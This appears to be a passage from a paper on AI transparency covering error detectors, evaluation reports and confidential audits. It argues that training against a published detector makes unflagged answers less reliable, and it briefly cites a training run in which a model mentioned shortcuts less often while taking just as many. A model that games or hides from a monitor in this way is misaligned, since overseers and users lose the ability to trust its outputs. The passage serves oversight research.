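Publishing how often a detector flags answers gives the developer a reason to make it flag fewer. Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the detector flags 150 answers, including 80 of the wrong ones. Of the 850 unflagged answers, 20 are wrong, or about 2%. The developer then retrains the assistant until the detector flags only 50 answers. If the assistant still gets 100 answers wrong and the detector now flags only 25 of those, 75 of the 950 unflagged answers are wrong, or about 8%. A user who trusts unflagged answers is therefore worse off after the retraining. Something similar happened in the training run that Google described in its Gemini 4 Argon report, where the model mentioned shortcuts less often but took no fewer of them.

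Secrecy would not prevent this, because the developer can train against a signal it has not disclosed. A report can make the problem visible by stating whether training used the signal and giving the share of errors the signal catches on fresh questions after each update. Training on error signals might also help models act on the signals they already carry, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, though they did not try it.

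### Misleading alarms and unread reports

A flag can mislead people even when every figure about it is true. With the improved assistant, 83% of flagged answers are right, but a user who sees a red icon may assume the answer is wrong. The developer could word the warning differently ("answers like this are right about 83% of the time") or raise the cutoff so that fewer right answers get a flag. Early results may also be too rough to publish without caveats. METR dealt with this by publishing its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol with the reasons to distrust them, which was more informative than saying nothing.

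The objection that nobody reads these reports is harder to answer. The GPT-6 Astra card is more than 70 pages long, and we can't expect a small business owner to study it before asking about mileage. *Evaluation Cards* shows the same record in two ways to help with this. Researchers see the missing settings listed one by one, while other readers see a plain sentence saying that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. Policy specialists interviewed for the paper wanted clear conclusions because they had little time for technical detail. A developer could go further and put one sentence beside the model's answer, with a link to the figures.

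A report can also help people who never read it. Most users of free ChatGPT will not have read OpenAI's report on the October update, but a journalist did, and told readers of a large Spanish-language news site that the new version made more mistakes. Hospitals, software companies and rival testers can also tell the people who depend on them what they learn from a report, but not what the developer left out of it.

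### Telling only the auditors

If developers can't publish some evidence, they can still show it to an outside auditor in confidence. The user then sees only the verdict, but that can be enough to change what she is justified in believing. Ruth's assistant gets 40% of tax questions right, but after a lucky run she has no reason to doubt it. If a competent auditor announced that the assistant had failed its tax test, Ruth would have a strong defeater without seeing any of the results. A pass can support a user's trust in the same way, provided she has reason to think the auditor was competent and free to fail the product.

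How much she can learn from a pass depends on what the auditor saw. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Their names are useful, but it would help more to know whether they had access to the model's internal signals or only to its answers. According to Buntz, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. An auditor should state publicly what access it had, what it asked for and didn't get, and whether anything it cannot publish affected its conclusion. METR's account of the redactions in its study of Anthropic shows that an auditor can do this without revealing confidential information.

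Even a perfect audit of the whole system doesn't help users identify the unreliable answers. Suppose an auditor examines the original assistant and the complete log of flags, and correctly certifies that 90% of its tax answers are right. This gives the user another good reason to believe a figure she already had. It doesn't help her when she receives a flagged answer, because she still can't see the flag and the answer has a 47% chance of being right. The auditor could approve the product only if it displays the flags or withholds the flagged answers. Without such a condition, confidential disclosure protects her against an assistant that is worse overall than it looks, but not against the 150 answers in 1,000 that the developer already has reason to doubt.
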